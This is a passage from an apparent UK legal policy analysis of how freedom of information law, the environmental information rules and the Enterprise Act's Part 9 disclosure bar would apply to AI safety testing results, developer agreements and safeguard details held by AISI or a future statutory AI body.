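| 24 (national security) | Withholding is reasonably necessary to safeguard national security | Yes | Scores (b), weaknesses (d) |
| 27 (international relations) | Release would be likely to harm relations with another state or UK interests abroad, or the information came from another state in confidence | Yes | Results from CAISI |
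| 31 (law enforcement) | Release would be likely to harm, for example, the prevention of crime | Yes | Weaknesses (d) |
| 36 (public affairs) | In a minister's reasonable opinion, release would be likely to inhibit frank advice or discussion, or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs | Yes | Exchanges with developers |
| 38 (health and safety) | Release would be likely to endanger someone | Yes | Weaknesses (d) |
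| 41 (confidence) | The body obtained the information from someone else, and release would be a breach of confidence open to a legal claim | No, but the law of confidence has its own public interest defence | Release dates (a), safeguard designs (c) |
| 43 (commercial interests) | The information is a trade secret, or release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes | Items (a) to (c), computing figures (e) |
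| 44 (statutory bars) | Another law forbids the body to disclose the information | No | Little at present |

Where the public interest test applies, the body can withhold information only if the case for the exemption outweighs the case for release. If the two are equal, it must disclose. In 2025, the Supreme Court decided by a majority, in later proceedings in *Montague*, that the public interests behind several qualified exemptions can be weighed together. This helps a body like AISI, since releasing a single test report might carry moderate commercial, diplomatic and security risks, none of them enough to justify secrecy alone.

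Several of the tests depend on whether disclosure is likely to cause harm, meaning a real and significant risk of it. The public body must do more than assert that risk. In advice based on its own decisions, the ICO praised the London Borough of Barnet, which kept parts of a stadium loan agreement secret under section 43 by giving detailed and specific arguments. It criticised the Treasury, in a dispute about a contractor's pay, for overlooking facts that were already public. AISI would face the same difficulty in withholding a safeguard's general design if the developer had already published it in a system card.

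### Information obtained from a developer

A safeguard design that a developer sent in confidence meets both conditions of section 41, and an unannounced release date meets them until launch. According to the ICO's *Section 41*, a short guide for officials, marking a document "confidential" is not enough. The ICO's *Information provided in confidence (section 41)* (2017) also requires that a claim for breach of confidence be likely to succeed.

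Section 41 is an absolute exemption, so FOIA's own public interest test does not apply, but the public interest is a defence under the law of confidence. According to one tribunal decision published by The National Archives, this defence differs from FOIA's test because the tribunal starts from a presumption that the confidence should be kept and counts a company's purely private interests in favour of secrecy. If the arguments for and against disclosure were evenly balanced, a requester would therefore win under section 43 but lose under section 41.

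The most useful ruling on what a body has "obtained" concerns a 1999 agreement between Derry City Council and Ryanair on the use of the city's airport. A Belfast newspaper asked how much the airline paid. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Withholding “confidential” information under FOI* (2007) describes how the council released some details but redacted the airport charges, ground handling charges and marketing support. In 2006 the Information Tribunal, which heard these appeals before the First-tier Tribunal took over, held that section 41 did not apply because the council had agreed the terms with Ryanair rather than obtained them from it. Section 43 did apply, but the tribunal found that the public interest favoured release.

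On that reasoning, section 41 would not protect most of an AISI testing agreement. OpenAI's contracts with private testers make their own terms confidential, but a similar clause in a government agreement would not mean that the government obtained the jointly negotiated terms from the company. A technical annex describing the developer's safeguards would be different, because those facts existed before the negotiation and came from the developer.

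The Cabinet Office would probably argue instead that publishing the terms would cause commercial harm. In *Derry*, the tribunal refused to speculate about harm to Ryanair, which had given it no evidence. Officials would therefore need the developer to explain, for example, what a competitor could learn from how many weeks of access the developer had promised.

### Test scores the body produced itself

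A test score (b) is harder to fit within section 41 than the price in the Derry agreement. AISI's staff write the tasks, run them and mark the answers, so no developer supplies the result. An agreement may oblige AISI to keep the score secret, but the score could still fall outside section 41 because AISI produced it.

The developer has a reasonable counterargument, since AISI can produce a score only by using the developer's model and may receive the model's answers from the developer's own servers. *Information Commissioner v Driver and Thanet District Council* (2020), an Upper Tribunal case about the names of exporters, gives this argument some support. The First-tier Tribunal had decided that section 41 did not protect the names, but the Upper Tribunal set that decision aside and directed a new panel to treat them as information the council had obtained from someone else. On this approach,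 the origin of each fact matters more than who wrote the document containing it.

Section 41 probably has to be applied to each part of an AISI report separately. Passages that reveal a developer's safeguard design remain information obtained from the developer, wherever AISI copies them. The model's raw answers could be treated either as obtained information or as AISI's own. AISI produces its scoring and conclusions itself, so section 41 should not cover them. Neither the Commissioner nor a tribunal appears to have decided how the section applies to AI testing.

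Without section 41, the Cabinet Office would have to rely on qualified exemptions to withhold scores. Its case under section 43 would be strong before launch, because disclosing a bad result could drive away customers before the developer could fix the problem. Once the model is on sale, buyers have a much stronger claim to know how it performed.

Section 22A, which Parliament added in 2014, protects research in progress. It can cover data that will never appear in the final report, which suits AISI's practice of publishing only some of its results. But the programme must be continuing towards publication, and the harm must fall on the research, an individual participant or a public authority. Harm to the developer does not count. AISI could argue that releasing its test questions early would spoil the research, but it could not use the exemption indefinitely for a finished evaluation that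 it had decided not to publish.

Section 22, which covers information that a body already intends to publish, also has limits. The Department for Work and Pensions relied on it to withhold a list of AI tools that it planned to put on a public register. The ICO (2025) ruled against the department and gave it 30 days to release the list, apart from entries it had already published.

Section 36 depends on a minister's opinion, which need only be reasonable. It suits emails in which AISI and a developer argue frankly about what a result means. For statistical information, however, the body must show that harm is likely, rather than rely on the minister's opinion. If a tribunal regarded test scores as statistics, they would be harder to withhold under section 36 than the emails discussing them.

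### Unfixed weaknesses and national security

The unfixed weakness (d) is the easiest item to withhold, even though section 41 probably does not cover it. Publishing a working method for getting a model to attack computer networks would be likely to help criminals, so section 31 would apply. If the method instead helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, section 38 would apply as well. The public interest would strongly favour withholding the method until the developer had fixed the flaw. After that, the body would need a better reason to withhold it, such as a risk that the same method still worked on other models.

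Under section 24, an authority can withhold information without proving that disclosure is likely to cause harm. The First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) summarises the case law, under which withholding must be reasonably necessary for national security and tribunals should think very carefully before overriding an authority's sincere view. Even an unlikely harm can justify withholding information if it would be serious enough.

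The facts of that case resemble what a request about AISI might involve. Edward Williams asked the Home Office for all the reports of its Extremism Analysis Unit and a dated list of their titles. The unit does research and has no operational role, and Williams argued that the titles would reveal only broad themes. The tribunal examined all 216 titles in private and ruled that the full list would show extremists what the government was studying and what it had missed. It made an exception for 26 titles that the Home Office had disclosed in 2019. It also rejected releasing the reports in redacted form, because redaction would have left almost nothing meaningful.

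A full list of AISI's cyber evaluations, with dates, could reveal gaps in the same way. But the *Williams* ruling does not bind other tribunals, and its reasoning is weaker for a list that would show only which companies' models AISI had tested, because an attacker gains little from knowing that AISI tested a well-known chatbot.

The Commissioner has already upheld a section 24 claim by AISI's former department, DSIT. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a notice of 11 November, concerned a request for information connected with the 2024 general election. DSIT first withheld a report in full, then released it with redactions during the Commissioner's investigation. The Commissioner agreed that national security justified the redactions, and the requester appealed to the tribunal. Complaining can help requesters even when they lose, since this one obtained some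 or most of the report.

Material from the intelligence agencies has stronger protection. Section 23 covers anything that the agencies it lists supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to them, and no public interest can override it. GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, is listed, so the exemption would cover the NCSC's contribution to a joint evaluation. AISI is not listed, and its own cyber research does not qualify simply because the subject is security. To withhold that research, the government would have to use section 24, which requires weighing the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in withholding.

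Section 27 similarly protects foreign material. The American testing institute CAISI is part of a foreign government, so results it sends in confidence are exempt without proof of harm, subject to the public interest test. Public bodies would probably also withhold correspondence about the White House's September 2026 request to delay British access to new models, on the ground that release would damage relations with Washington.

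### Refusing to confirm or deny

Confirming that a document exists can itself reveal confidential information. If someone requests AISI's results on an unannounced model, a refusal that cites commercial harm confirms that the model exists. Most exemptions therefore allow a body to neither confirm nor deny that it holds the information, if doing either would cause the harm that the exemption is meant to prevent.

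SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) describes a case in which HMRC tried too late to neither confirm nor deny that it held information. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in research and development tax relief, asked whether and how HMRC's compliance team for that relief used large language models. HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it, saying that disclosure would harm tax collection. After Elsbury complained to the Commissioner, HMRC said it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding anything. The Commissioner accepted this, reasoning that confirming or denying could help fraudsters.

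The tribunal overturned the decision in 2025. It found that HMRC could not withdraw a clear confirmation and had offered no evidence that confirming or denying its use of AI would increase fraud. It would have ruled against HMRC even if the exemption had applied, giving weight to the need for accountability when government uses AI in a core function and to evidence that HMRC's lack of transparency was discouraging legitimate claims. It ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information, then either release it or give a proper refusal.

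Elsbury did not win the documents themselves, and the case was about the government's own use of AI. The more useful lesson for AISI is that a policy of neither confirming nor denying works only if officials give the same answer whether or not they have the model. Narayan's silence about early access in January 2026 fitted such a policy, but after his October remark about Gemini 4 Argon, the Cabinet Office could hardly refuse to confirm that test. If ministers announce the tests they are happy to discuss, the public may also draw conclusions from their silence about others.

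### How a statutory bar removes the balance

Suppose AISI found that a model already on sale was unusually good at helping people break into hospital networks. Under the present law, the Cabinet Office would have to show why releasing the finding would be harmful, then persuade the Commissioner that the harm outweighed the hospitals' interest in knowing. If Parliament created an AI body and banned it from disclosing such findings, section 44 would exempt them. The body would only have to show that the ban covered the information, and the Commissioner would not weigh the public interest, including the hospitals' interest in knowing.

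An information gateway would rarely help the requester, for reasons given in the ICO's *Prohibitions on disclosure (section 44)*. A gateway often permits disclosure for the purposes of the body's functions, but answering FOIA requests is a general duty of all public bodies, not a function Parliament gave specifically to one of them. Many gateways are also limited to a purpose such as legal proceedings, while a FOIA release makes the information available to everyone.

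FOIA itself cannot supply the permission either, because section 44 exempts information if the law forbids its disclosure "otherwise than under this Act". Steven Smyrl requested an entry from the 1921 census. The statistics legislation allowed disclosures that another enactment required, and he argued that FOIA was such an enactment. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2012, because section 44's wording rules out using FOIA to override a statutory bar.

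Another ruling makes gateways even less useful to requesters. Gerry Morrissey asked the communications regulator Ofcom for detailed statistics about broadcasters' employees, which Ofcom had collected to check compliance with equal opportunities rules. The Communications Act 2003 barred Ofcom from disclosing information about a business without its consent, but included a gateway for disclosure that helped Ofcom carry out its functions. Promoting equal opportunities was one of those functions, so Morrissey said Ofcom should have used the gateway. In 2011 the Upper Tribunal held that neither the Commissioner nor the First-tier Tribunal could decide whether Ofcom's refusal to use it was reasonable. A requester challenging such a refusal would have to seek judicial review in the High Court, which costs far more than a complaint to the Commissioner.

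What the bar covers depends on its exact wording. The law on the Local Government Ombudsman forbids disclosure of information "obtained" in an investigation. In 2008 the Information Tribunal held that this covered only information from outside the organisation, and so not internal memos about how staff were running the investigation. A later tribunal added that an internal document is covered if it contains facts from outside. An AI body with a similar bar would keep safeguard designs (c) secret, but its scores (b) might remain open to requests. A bar on all information "held in connection with its functions" would cover both.

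Parliament can also limit how a statutory bar on disclosure applies under FOIA. HMRC's bar creates an exemption only where release would identify a person, which includes a company. A similar rule for an AI body would protect test results that identify a company and leave aggregate figures, like those in AISI's trends report, to the ordinary exemptions.

Other public bodies may hold the same information, and the requester can ask them instead. In a 2012 case, an NHS trust had sent papers to the health service ombudsman and then refused to release them, citing the ombudsman's statutory bar on disclosure. The tribunal held that the bar did not apply to the trust that had supplied the papers. The ICO accepts this but, relying on a 2008 High Court ruling, considers that the bar does apply to anyone who receives information from the ombudsman. If an AI body sent a hospital a warning, whether the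 hospital could release it would therefore depend on how Parliament worded the AI body's bar.

### Energy figures under the environmental rules

A statutory bar on disclosure may not apply to figures for the energy used to train or run a model (e). A request for environmental information falls under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which create a separate right of access with its own exceptions. The definition of environmental information includes information on energy and emissions that affect the environment, and on activities likely to affect it. The electricity consumption of a large training run probably falls within this definition.

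The amount of computing used is less certain to count as environmental information. It measures work done by chips, and a requester would have to connect it to the environmental effects of the training run. The Court of Appeal gave some support to such arguments in 2017, in a case about a request for an official review of the national smart meter programme. The court held that information about a project with environmental effects could be environmental even if the document requested did not discuss those effects.

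Regulation 5(6) disapplies any enactment or rule of law that would prevent disclosure under the Regulations. The ICO therefore advises that a statutory bar on disclosure cannot by itself block the release of environmental information, although the bar may be relevant when a body applies one of the Regulations' own exceptions. Parliament could expressly exclude the Regulations in a new AI Act, but ministers would have to explain how the exclusion was compatible with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information to which the UK remains a party.

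One exception covers confidential commercial information. It is subject to a public interest test and a presumption in favour of disclosure, and it does not apply to information on emissions. A developer could therefore have a reasonable chance of keeping its total electricity use secret, because a competitor might use the figure to infer its costs, but a much poorer chance of keeping secret the emissions from gas turbines at its data centre.

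Another exception protects people who supplied information voluntarily, unless the body could have compelled them to supply it. AISI currently has no such power, so the exception protects energy data that developers give it. Developers would lose this protection if Parliament gave an AI body the power to require information.

### Decisions and requests so far

The Commissioner and the tribunals do not appear to have ruled on any request for AISI's testing agreements or evaluation results. The closest decision on a technology company's dealings with AISI's former department is ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), issued on 5 December. The requester wanted information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment by its cloud computing business. DSIT released some of it and withheld the rest, mainly under sections 36 and 43. The Commissioner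 upheld both exemptions and did not require DSIT to take any further steps.

The decision suggests that the Cabinet Office could protect much of what it says to developers in negotiations. It is a weaker guide to the treatment of test results, because a plan to build data centres does not raise the same public interest as evidence that a product on sale is dangerous.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained its reasoning more fully in its *Response* (2025) to a request for the papers from meetings that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had held with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others. The reply took eight weeks. The department argued that releasing details of how companies had developed their technologies would harm the companies commercially and make them reluctant to engage with government. It also relied on the "mosaic effect", the risk that someone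 could combine harmless-looking details with other public information to find weaknesses in the companies' services.

Both arguments would apply to a request about AISI. The first is plausible while developers cooperate voluntarily, since they could respond to a release by withholding their next model. It would be much weaker if a statutory body could compel them to cooperate. The mosaic argument is harder for outsiders to test, because the public body can always say that the missing pieces are the sensitive ones. Requesters can at least insist that the Commissioner see the material, as the tribunal did in *Williams*.

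Requests on more routine matters have had some success. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records a request about a conference that AISI was organising in San Francisco. The requester asked about the budget, the guest list and how AISI had chosen the guests, and received a partial answer within a week.

In 2026 a consultancy called Valliance used FOIA to check progress under the government's memorandum with OpenAI. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* reported that the technology department had run no trials under it in more than seven months. The answer revealed no trade secret, and the public learned more from it about the memorandum's practical effect than from the memorandum's text. A similarly narrow question, such as how many models AISI tested before release last year, might succeed where a request for the reports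 would fail.

### ARIA, a research agency outside FOIA

Parliament can also leave a body outside FOIA altogether. It did so with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research, including work on AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created the agency but did not add it to FOIA's list of public authorities.

Ministers said ARIA would be a small body that needed to move quickly, and that handling requests would take up staff time. They had modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Opposition MPs and the Campaign for Freedom of Information replied that DARPA is subject to American freedom of information law and receives only a few dozen requests a year. They also argued that FOIA's exemptions already protect research in progress and commercial secrets.

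The critics had the stronger argument about workload, especially since a public body can refuse expensive requests. Certainty is a better reason for exclusion, at least for an AI body. A developer can never be sure how a tribunal will weigh the public interest in a test score (b), whereas exclusion guarantees that no tribunal will decide the question. Section 44 can offer nearly the same certainty for developers' information while leaving the body's spending and management open to requests.

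ARIA publishes an annual report, audited accounts, the aims of its research programmes and the names of the teams it funds. These show who received money for AI safety research, but ARIA can choose whether to disclose why it rejected a team or whether an adviser warned against a project. People can still request information from government departments and universities that deal with ARIA. ARIA probably also has to answer requests for environmental information, because the 2004 Regulations define a public authority more broadly than FOIA does.

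Ministers could bring ARIA under FOIA by order, without a new Act, because legislation created it and a minister appoints some of its board. They can also list a body for only some of the information it holds. FOIA has always applied to the BBC in a similar way, excluding material held for journalism, art or literature. If Parliament treated an AI body this way, people could request information about its budget, staffing and contracts, but not about anything connected with model testing. A hospital that wanted to see a test score would then have no right to it under FOIA, as is already the case with information held by ARIA.

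## The Competition and Markets Authority under Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers, studies markets and enforces competition and consumer law. Companies send it contracts, sales figures and internal strategy papers, and Part 9 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* makes it a crime to disclose most of that material without permission. However, Part 9 lets the CMA disclose information for its own statutory purposes if it first considers the harm disclosure could cause. This allows it to publish long decisions about named companies, including one in 2025 about Microsoft and OpenAI.

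### What the bar covers

Section 237 of the Enterprise Act 2002 forbids the disclosure of "specified information" that relates to an individual's affairs or to the business of an undertaking, which usually means a company. Section 238 defines specified information as information that comes to a public authority in connection with its functions under certain laws. These laws include the Act's own rules on mergers and market investigations, and those in a longer list in Schedule 14, which ministers can amend. Better Regulation's *Information sharing* (2024) reproduces a provision that added the CMA's new powers over the largest digital companies to that list.

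The bar on disclosure applies even to information that is not secret. The CMA often asks companies for information informally, and the bar covers what they provide voluntarily as fully as what they are legally required to provide. If AISI became a statutory body subject to a similar bar, that bar would protect whatever developers sent it by agreement.

It is harder to say whether Part 9 covers the body's own findings. A safeguard design (c) clearly "comes to" a tester, but a test score (b) that the tester's staff produce arguably does not. The explanatory notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002* confirm that Part 9 does not restrict anything outside the definition, so this distinction could determine whether a score is protected at all. Tribunals made a similar distinction when they interpreted the word "obtained" in the ombudsman's statutory bar. A cautious lawyer would probably treat scores as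 covered until a court ruled otherwise, because they reveal how a company's product behaves.

The bar on disclosing information lasts as long as the company it concerns exists, or for life if it concerns an individual. This is far longer than the two-year limit in OpenAI's contracts with private testers. The bar lifts once someone has lawfully made the information public, but a leak that breaks the bar or another legal duty does not lift it. If an employee leaked a release date in breach of confidence and every newspaper printed it, officials still could not confirm the date until the developer announced it.

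### Gateways within the UK

Section 239 permits any disclosure if the authority has consent from the company or individual the information concerns and from the person who supplied it, if the authority knows who that is. If a cloud provider told the CMA how much computing power a developer rented, the CMA would need consent from both the provider and the developer to disclose that information under this section.

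Section 241(1) allows an authority to disclose information "for the purpose of facilitating the exercise" of any of its statutory functions, whether or not the company agrees. According to the CMA's *Transparency and disclosure* (2026), the guidance in force since 23 July, this and consent are the gateways the CMA most commonly considers when it needs to disclose information for an investigation.

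The gateway has limits. In *Ingenious Media*, the Supreme Court read a similar HMRC permission narrowly. The CMA is better placed than HMRC was, because section 6 of the Enterprise Act gives it the function of informing the public about matters related to its work, so it can argue that publishing a report is one of its functions. If Parliament copied Part 9 for an AI body but gave that body only the function of testing models, the same gateway would permit much less disclosure.

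Once the CMA has published information through this gateway, anyone can repeat it. If the CMA discloses it privately, the recipient may use it only for the CMA's purpose and needs the CMA's agreement to pass it on. An AI body with this power could warn a hospital trust about an unfixed weakness (d), but the trust would need the body's permission to forward the warning to its software supplier.

Section 241(3) permits disclosure to help someone else carry out functions under the Enterprise Act or the laws listed in Schedule 15. The CMA shares information with sector regulators such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, and generally does not warn the company first. It sometimes refuses requests, for example when the other regulator could get the information faster with its own powers. If an AI body operated under the same rules, a developer would have to expect other regulators to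 see the information it supplied.

Section 242 allows the CMA to disclose information to anyone in connection with a criminal investigation or prosecution in the UK, as long as the disclosure is proportionate to its aim. Section 241A, which covers disclosure to private litigants, is much narrower. It applies only to information and court proceedings that ministers have prescribed, and it excludes anything from a merger, market or competition investigation. If similar wording applied to a public body that tests AI models, someone injured by an AI product could not count on obtaining the test results for a compensation claim.

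Part 9 also does not affect powers to disclose information that exist elsewhere in the law. For example, the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to give the intelligence agencies information for the purposes of their functions, despite other restrictions on disclosure. An AI body subject to a bar like the one in Part 9 could therefore report a weakness (d) to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, without a new gateway.

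### Disclosure to foreign authorities

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 rewrote the overseas gateways, the provisions that allow disclosure to foreign authorities, and the new versions took full effect in January 2025. Section 243A allows disclosure that helps both the British authority and a foreign one, for instance when both are investigating the same merger. Section 243B allows disclosure that helps only the foreign authority. Both sections cover criminal investigations and civil enforcement of competition, consumer and similar laws, but neither covers information from a British market investigation. Section 243C allows sharing under international arrangements that ministers have designated.

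Before using section 243A or 243B, the British authority must consider whether the other country adequately protects confidential information and people's right not to incriminate themselves. If the disclosure would help only the foreign authority, the British authority must also consider how serious the matter is and whether the other country would do the same in return. Ministers can block a disclosure if they think the investigation or court case belongs in the UK or in a third country.

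The foreign authority needs consent to use the information for a new purpose or pass it on, unless its own law requires it to do so. The CMA asks foreign authorities to warn it if that happens, so that they can discuss how to limit the harm, but it cannot promise a company that a document sent abroad will stay secret.

These gateways would be of little use to an AI body that wanted to share results with CAISI, the American testing institute. Part 9 defines an overseas public authority by its role in investigating crime or enforcing the law, whereas CAISI evaluates models and works on standards. The AI body would need the developer's consent or would have to use the gateway for disclosures that help it carry out its own functions, which the CMA considers open to foreign recipients too. Joint testing could qualify under that gateway if Parliament had made international cooperation one of the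 body's functions.

### Weighing the harm

Having a gateway is not enough. Section 244 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* requires an authority to consider three things before it discloses specified information:

- the need to leave out "sensitive information", meaning information whose disclosure the authority thinks would be contrary to the public interest
- the need to leave out commercial or private information, meaning information whose disclosure it thinks might significantly harm a company's legitimate business interests or an individual's interests
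- how far disclosing that commercial or private information is necessary for the authority's purpose.

The authority must leave out harmful material only "so far as practicable", and it can disclose a damaging commercial fact if the purpose of the disclosure requires it. The definitions in section 246A of the *Enterprise Act 2002* also favour the authority, because the test is what it "thinks" would cause harm. A company challenging that judgement would normally have to show that the authority had acted unlawfully or irrationally, since a court would not substitute its own view. However, a court would probably decide for itself whether a gateway applied, as the Supreme Court did in *Ingenious Media*.

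An AI body applying the test would treat a poor score differently from the method behind it. If the body published a poor score (b) for a model on sale, the developer might lose customers. It is debatable whether hiding a dangerous defect is a "legitimate" business interest, and even if it is, a body responsible for warning the public could decide that it had to name the product. It would not have to publish the exact words that defeat the model's safeguards (d), and doing so would be contrary to the public interest.

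When a decision is finely balanced, the CMA gives particular weight to whether due process requires disclosure, so that companies under investigation can answer the case against them. This is sensible for a body that can block mergers and impose fines. An AI body that mainly informs the public would need a tie-breaker that considers users who are not parties to any case.

The last subsection of section 244 still refers to paragraphs (a) and (b) of subsection (3), although Parliament removed those paragraphs in the 2024 rewrite. Anyone copying the section would also need to correct this cross-reference.

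### The criminal offence

Under section 245 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, it is an offence to disclose information in breach of Part 9's bar on disclosure, to send it abroad against a minister's direction, or to use information received through a gateway for a purpose that Part 9 does not permit. The maximum penalty is two years' imprisonment, a fine or both. Recipients, such as consultants or other regulators, could be prosecuted as well as officials.

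The section contains no public interest defence, and no defence for an official who reasonably but wrongly believed that a gateway applied. An official who used the right gateway but misjudged the harm would probably not commit the offence, because the offence depends on a breach of section 237 rather than section 244. The company would be more likely to challenge the authority's decision in court.

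### How the CMA handles confidentiality claims

The CMA asks companies to identify the information they consider confidential and to explain what harm disclosure could cause, how likely that harm is and how serious it would be. It rejects blanket claims of confidentiality and normally expects a non-confidential version of any important submission. A company that disputes a proposed publication in a merger or market case can ask the CMA's Procedural Officer to review it. The CMA makes the final decision, which can be challenged in court.

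The CMA usually treats business data as confidential if it is less than two years old and as unlikely to cause harm if it is older. An AI body would need a much shorter period, perhaps one that ended when the developer released the model, because frontier models improve so quickly that a two-year-old test score would describe a product few people still used.

When the CMA publishes a document containing confidential information, it can remove names, combine several companies' figures or replace an exact figure with a range. For market shares it uses two bands below 10% and ten-point bands above that. From "[30–40] per cent", a reader can tell that a company is large without learning its exact sales. Ranges could also work for the computing power used in training (e), though the bands would have to be much wider because models differ by factors of ten or more. Officials could use a band to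 check whether a model had crossed a regulatory threshold without giving rivals a precise estimate of its cost.

The CMA may set up a confidentiality ring when material is too sensitive to publish but too important to withhold from the companies in a case. The ring gives a small group, generally the companies' outside lawyers and economists, access to specified documents or data. These advisers sign undertakings and may not show the material to their clients without the CMA's consent. For more sensitive data, the CMA can use a disclosure room, normally on its own premises, with rules about what people bring in and take out.

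An AI body could use a confidentiality ring to let outside experts check its judgement of a safeguard design (c) without publishing the design. Choosing the members would be harder than it is for the CMA, because many of the people best able to assess a safeguard work for AI developers or may do so later, whereas competition lawyers rarely become engineers at a client's rival. A disclosure room would reduce the risk of copying, but members could still remember what they had read.

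The CMA generally publishes announcements that could affect share prices at 7 a.m., before markets open, and usually gives the companies involved the text at least an hour earlier. It never discusses the content with journalists in advance. An AI body could do the same when publishing a serious finding about a listed developer. The rule against discussing content with journalists would have prohibited HMRC's off-the-record briefing in *Ingenious Media*.

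### The Microsoft and OpenAI decision

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) illustrates these practices. The CMA had investigated whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it, which could have allowed the CMA to review their partnership as a merger. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not gained control. It published the full decision on 15 April, with confidential material removed. The table compares some of what it published with what it left out.

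| Subject | Published | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | $1 billion in 2019, $10 billion in 2023 and a total of over $13 billion | The sums invested in March 2021 and October 2024 |
| Latest annual revenue | About $245 billion worldwide for Microsoft and $3.5 billion for OpenAI | Each company's UK revenue |
| Governance | Microsoft cannot appoint a director of OpenAI | A right that Microsoft does have |
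| Computing | Microsoft must build supercomputers that OpenAI must buy | A description of one supercomputer and its planned delivery date |
| Intellectual property | Microsoft has an exclusive licence, with exceptions | Several limits on how the companies may use OpenAI's technology |

According to a note on the first page, the CMA made these changes at the companies' request for reasons of commercial confidentiality. The CMA does not justify each gap separately, but the likely reasons are that rivals could use the delivery date to plan their own launches, and that another cloud provider negotiating with OpenAI would like to know the terms Microsoft had obtained. Readers cannot tell how many other requests the CMA refused.

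The redactions make parts of the decision hard to follow. In the passage on computing, one sentence begins "By 2024, however, all of" and breaks off at a redaction. According to the next sentence, the companies therefore needed further agreements, so readers can tell that something important had changed but not what. The CMA relied particularly on OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing power. Readers can still follow this main argument because Microsoft had publicly announced in January 2025 that it was giving up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI.

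Readers can estimate one redacted figure, Microsoft's 2021 investment, from other figures the CMA published. Elsewhere the CMA gives $13 billion as the total of Microsoft's investments in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and subtracting the published sums for 2019 and 2023 leaves about $2 billion. An AI body could make the same mistake with test results. Sometimes it cannot prevent the calculation, as when Anthropic's own figures let readers separate Mythos 5 from AISI's combined total.

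### When redaction goes too far

The CMA can also withhold too much. In November 2021 it decided that Meta should sell GIPHY, an online library of animated images. Meta had bought GIPHY for $315 million, according to *Redacted reasons, the Carltona principle and dynamic competition* (2022), a note by the barristers' set Brick Court Chambers. The CMA had removed other companies' confidential information from the version of the decision it gave Meta, and Meta challenged the decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

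According to the law report by ICLR (2022), a publisher of court judgments, the tribunal had to decide whether the CMA had given adequate reasons if the redactions let Meta follow only the gist of them, and whether the redactions were unlawful under provisions that included sections 237, 241 and 244. The tribunal accepted most of the CMA's analysis of competition but found that the CMA had withheld too much from Meta and had not consulted it properly. Privacy International's *Meta Platforms v Competition and Markets Authority* records that the case went back to the CMA in July 2022, and that the CMA reached the same conclusion in October. This was almost 11 months after its original decision.

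An AI body with power to restrict a model could face the same problem. If it relied on a rival's confidential data to show that a developer's safeguard was unusually weak, it would have to tell that developer enough to respond. A confidentiality ring might be a fair compromise, as long as the developer's representatives in the ring understood the technology.

### Freedom of Information requests

The missing material usually cannot be obtained under FOIA, for reasons the Information Tribunal (2007) explained in *Dey v Information Commissioner and Office of Fair Trading*. Malcolm Dey had bought goods from an online company based in France and was unhappy with the service. In 2005 he asked Consumer Direct, a government advice service, how many complaints it had received about the company and how many it had passed on to local authorities. The Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors,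 later took over Consumer Direct and refused his request under Part 9.

Dey argued that the information was already public, because Hammersmith and Fulham council had told him how many complaints it had received. The tribunal replied that the national figures were different information, even if the two sets overlapped. Dey also pointed out that Part 9 preserves duties to disclose information under other laws, and argued that FOIA imposed such a duty. The tribunal disagreed, because FOIA imposes no duty to release information under an absolute exemption. It also gave the reason that later defeated Smyrl's request for the census entry.

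The gateway for an authority's own functions did not help Dey either. The tribunal held that section 241 gives the authority a power to disclose, not a duty, and that the authority must apply section 244 before using that power. FOIA could not bypass that process. The later *Morrissey* ruling on Ofcom is consistent with this.

Dey wanted only numbers, which he argued would help protect the public from unscrupulous traders. The tribunal called his public interest arguments "substantial and forceful" but did not weigh them, because the bar on disclosure decided the case. It criticised the Information Commissioner for saying that the bar covered "much" of the information when it covered all of it. Under a similar bar, an AI body could refuse to reveal how many safety incidents people had reported about a named model.

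The Scottish Information Commissioner had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2006 case about Dumfries and Galloway Council, holding that Scotland's freedom of information law did provide a separate duty to disclose. The tribunal declined to follow that decision. Mondaq's *Section 237(6) Of The Enterprise Act And FOI law* calls the result a "dichotomy" between English and Scottish practice. Parliament could avoid a similar dispute over an AI body by stating in the Act whether freedom of information laws override the bar.

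Part 9 can even justify a public body's refusal to say whether it holds information. In the ICO's *Office of Fair Trading* decision (2011), the Commissioner allowed the office to neither confirm nor deny that it held complaints about a company and its director. An AI body could use the same approach to avoid saying whether anyone had complained about a widely used model.

The CMA also considers that its in-depth merger and market investigations fall under FOIA's absolute exemption for documents given to a person conducting an inquiry under statute. If Parliament gave an AI body power to hold formal inquiries, the body might be able to rely on this exemption even without a statutory bar on disclosure.

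### What Part 9 would mean for an AI body

The greatest advantage of Part 9 over AISI's present position is that the developer cannot veto publication. AISI's unpublished terms may contain a veto, as OpenAI's contracts with private testers do. A body with the CMA's powers would consider the developer's objections and then decide for itself. Developers would also be better protected, because anyone who misused their secrets could go to prison, including people who had received the information from the body.

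Confidentiality claims take time to handle because officials have to read each one, test the reasons and check that the published text does not reveal what they removed. The CMA may refuse a confidentiality ring partly because of the resources needed to run it and the risk of human error. In the Microsoft case, 41 days passed between the decision and the publication of the full text, though redaction may not account for all of that time. A delay that long would matter more for an AI body, because it could last as long as the testing period before a model's launch. The body could reduce the problem by publishing a short warning first and the detailed evidence later.

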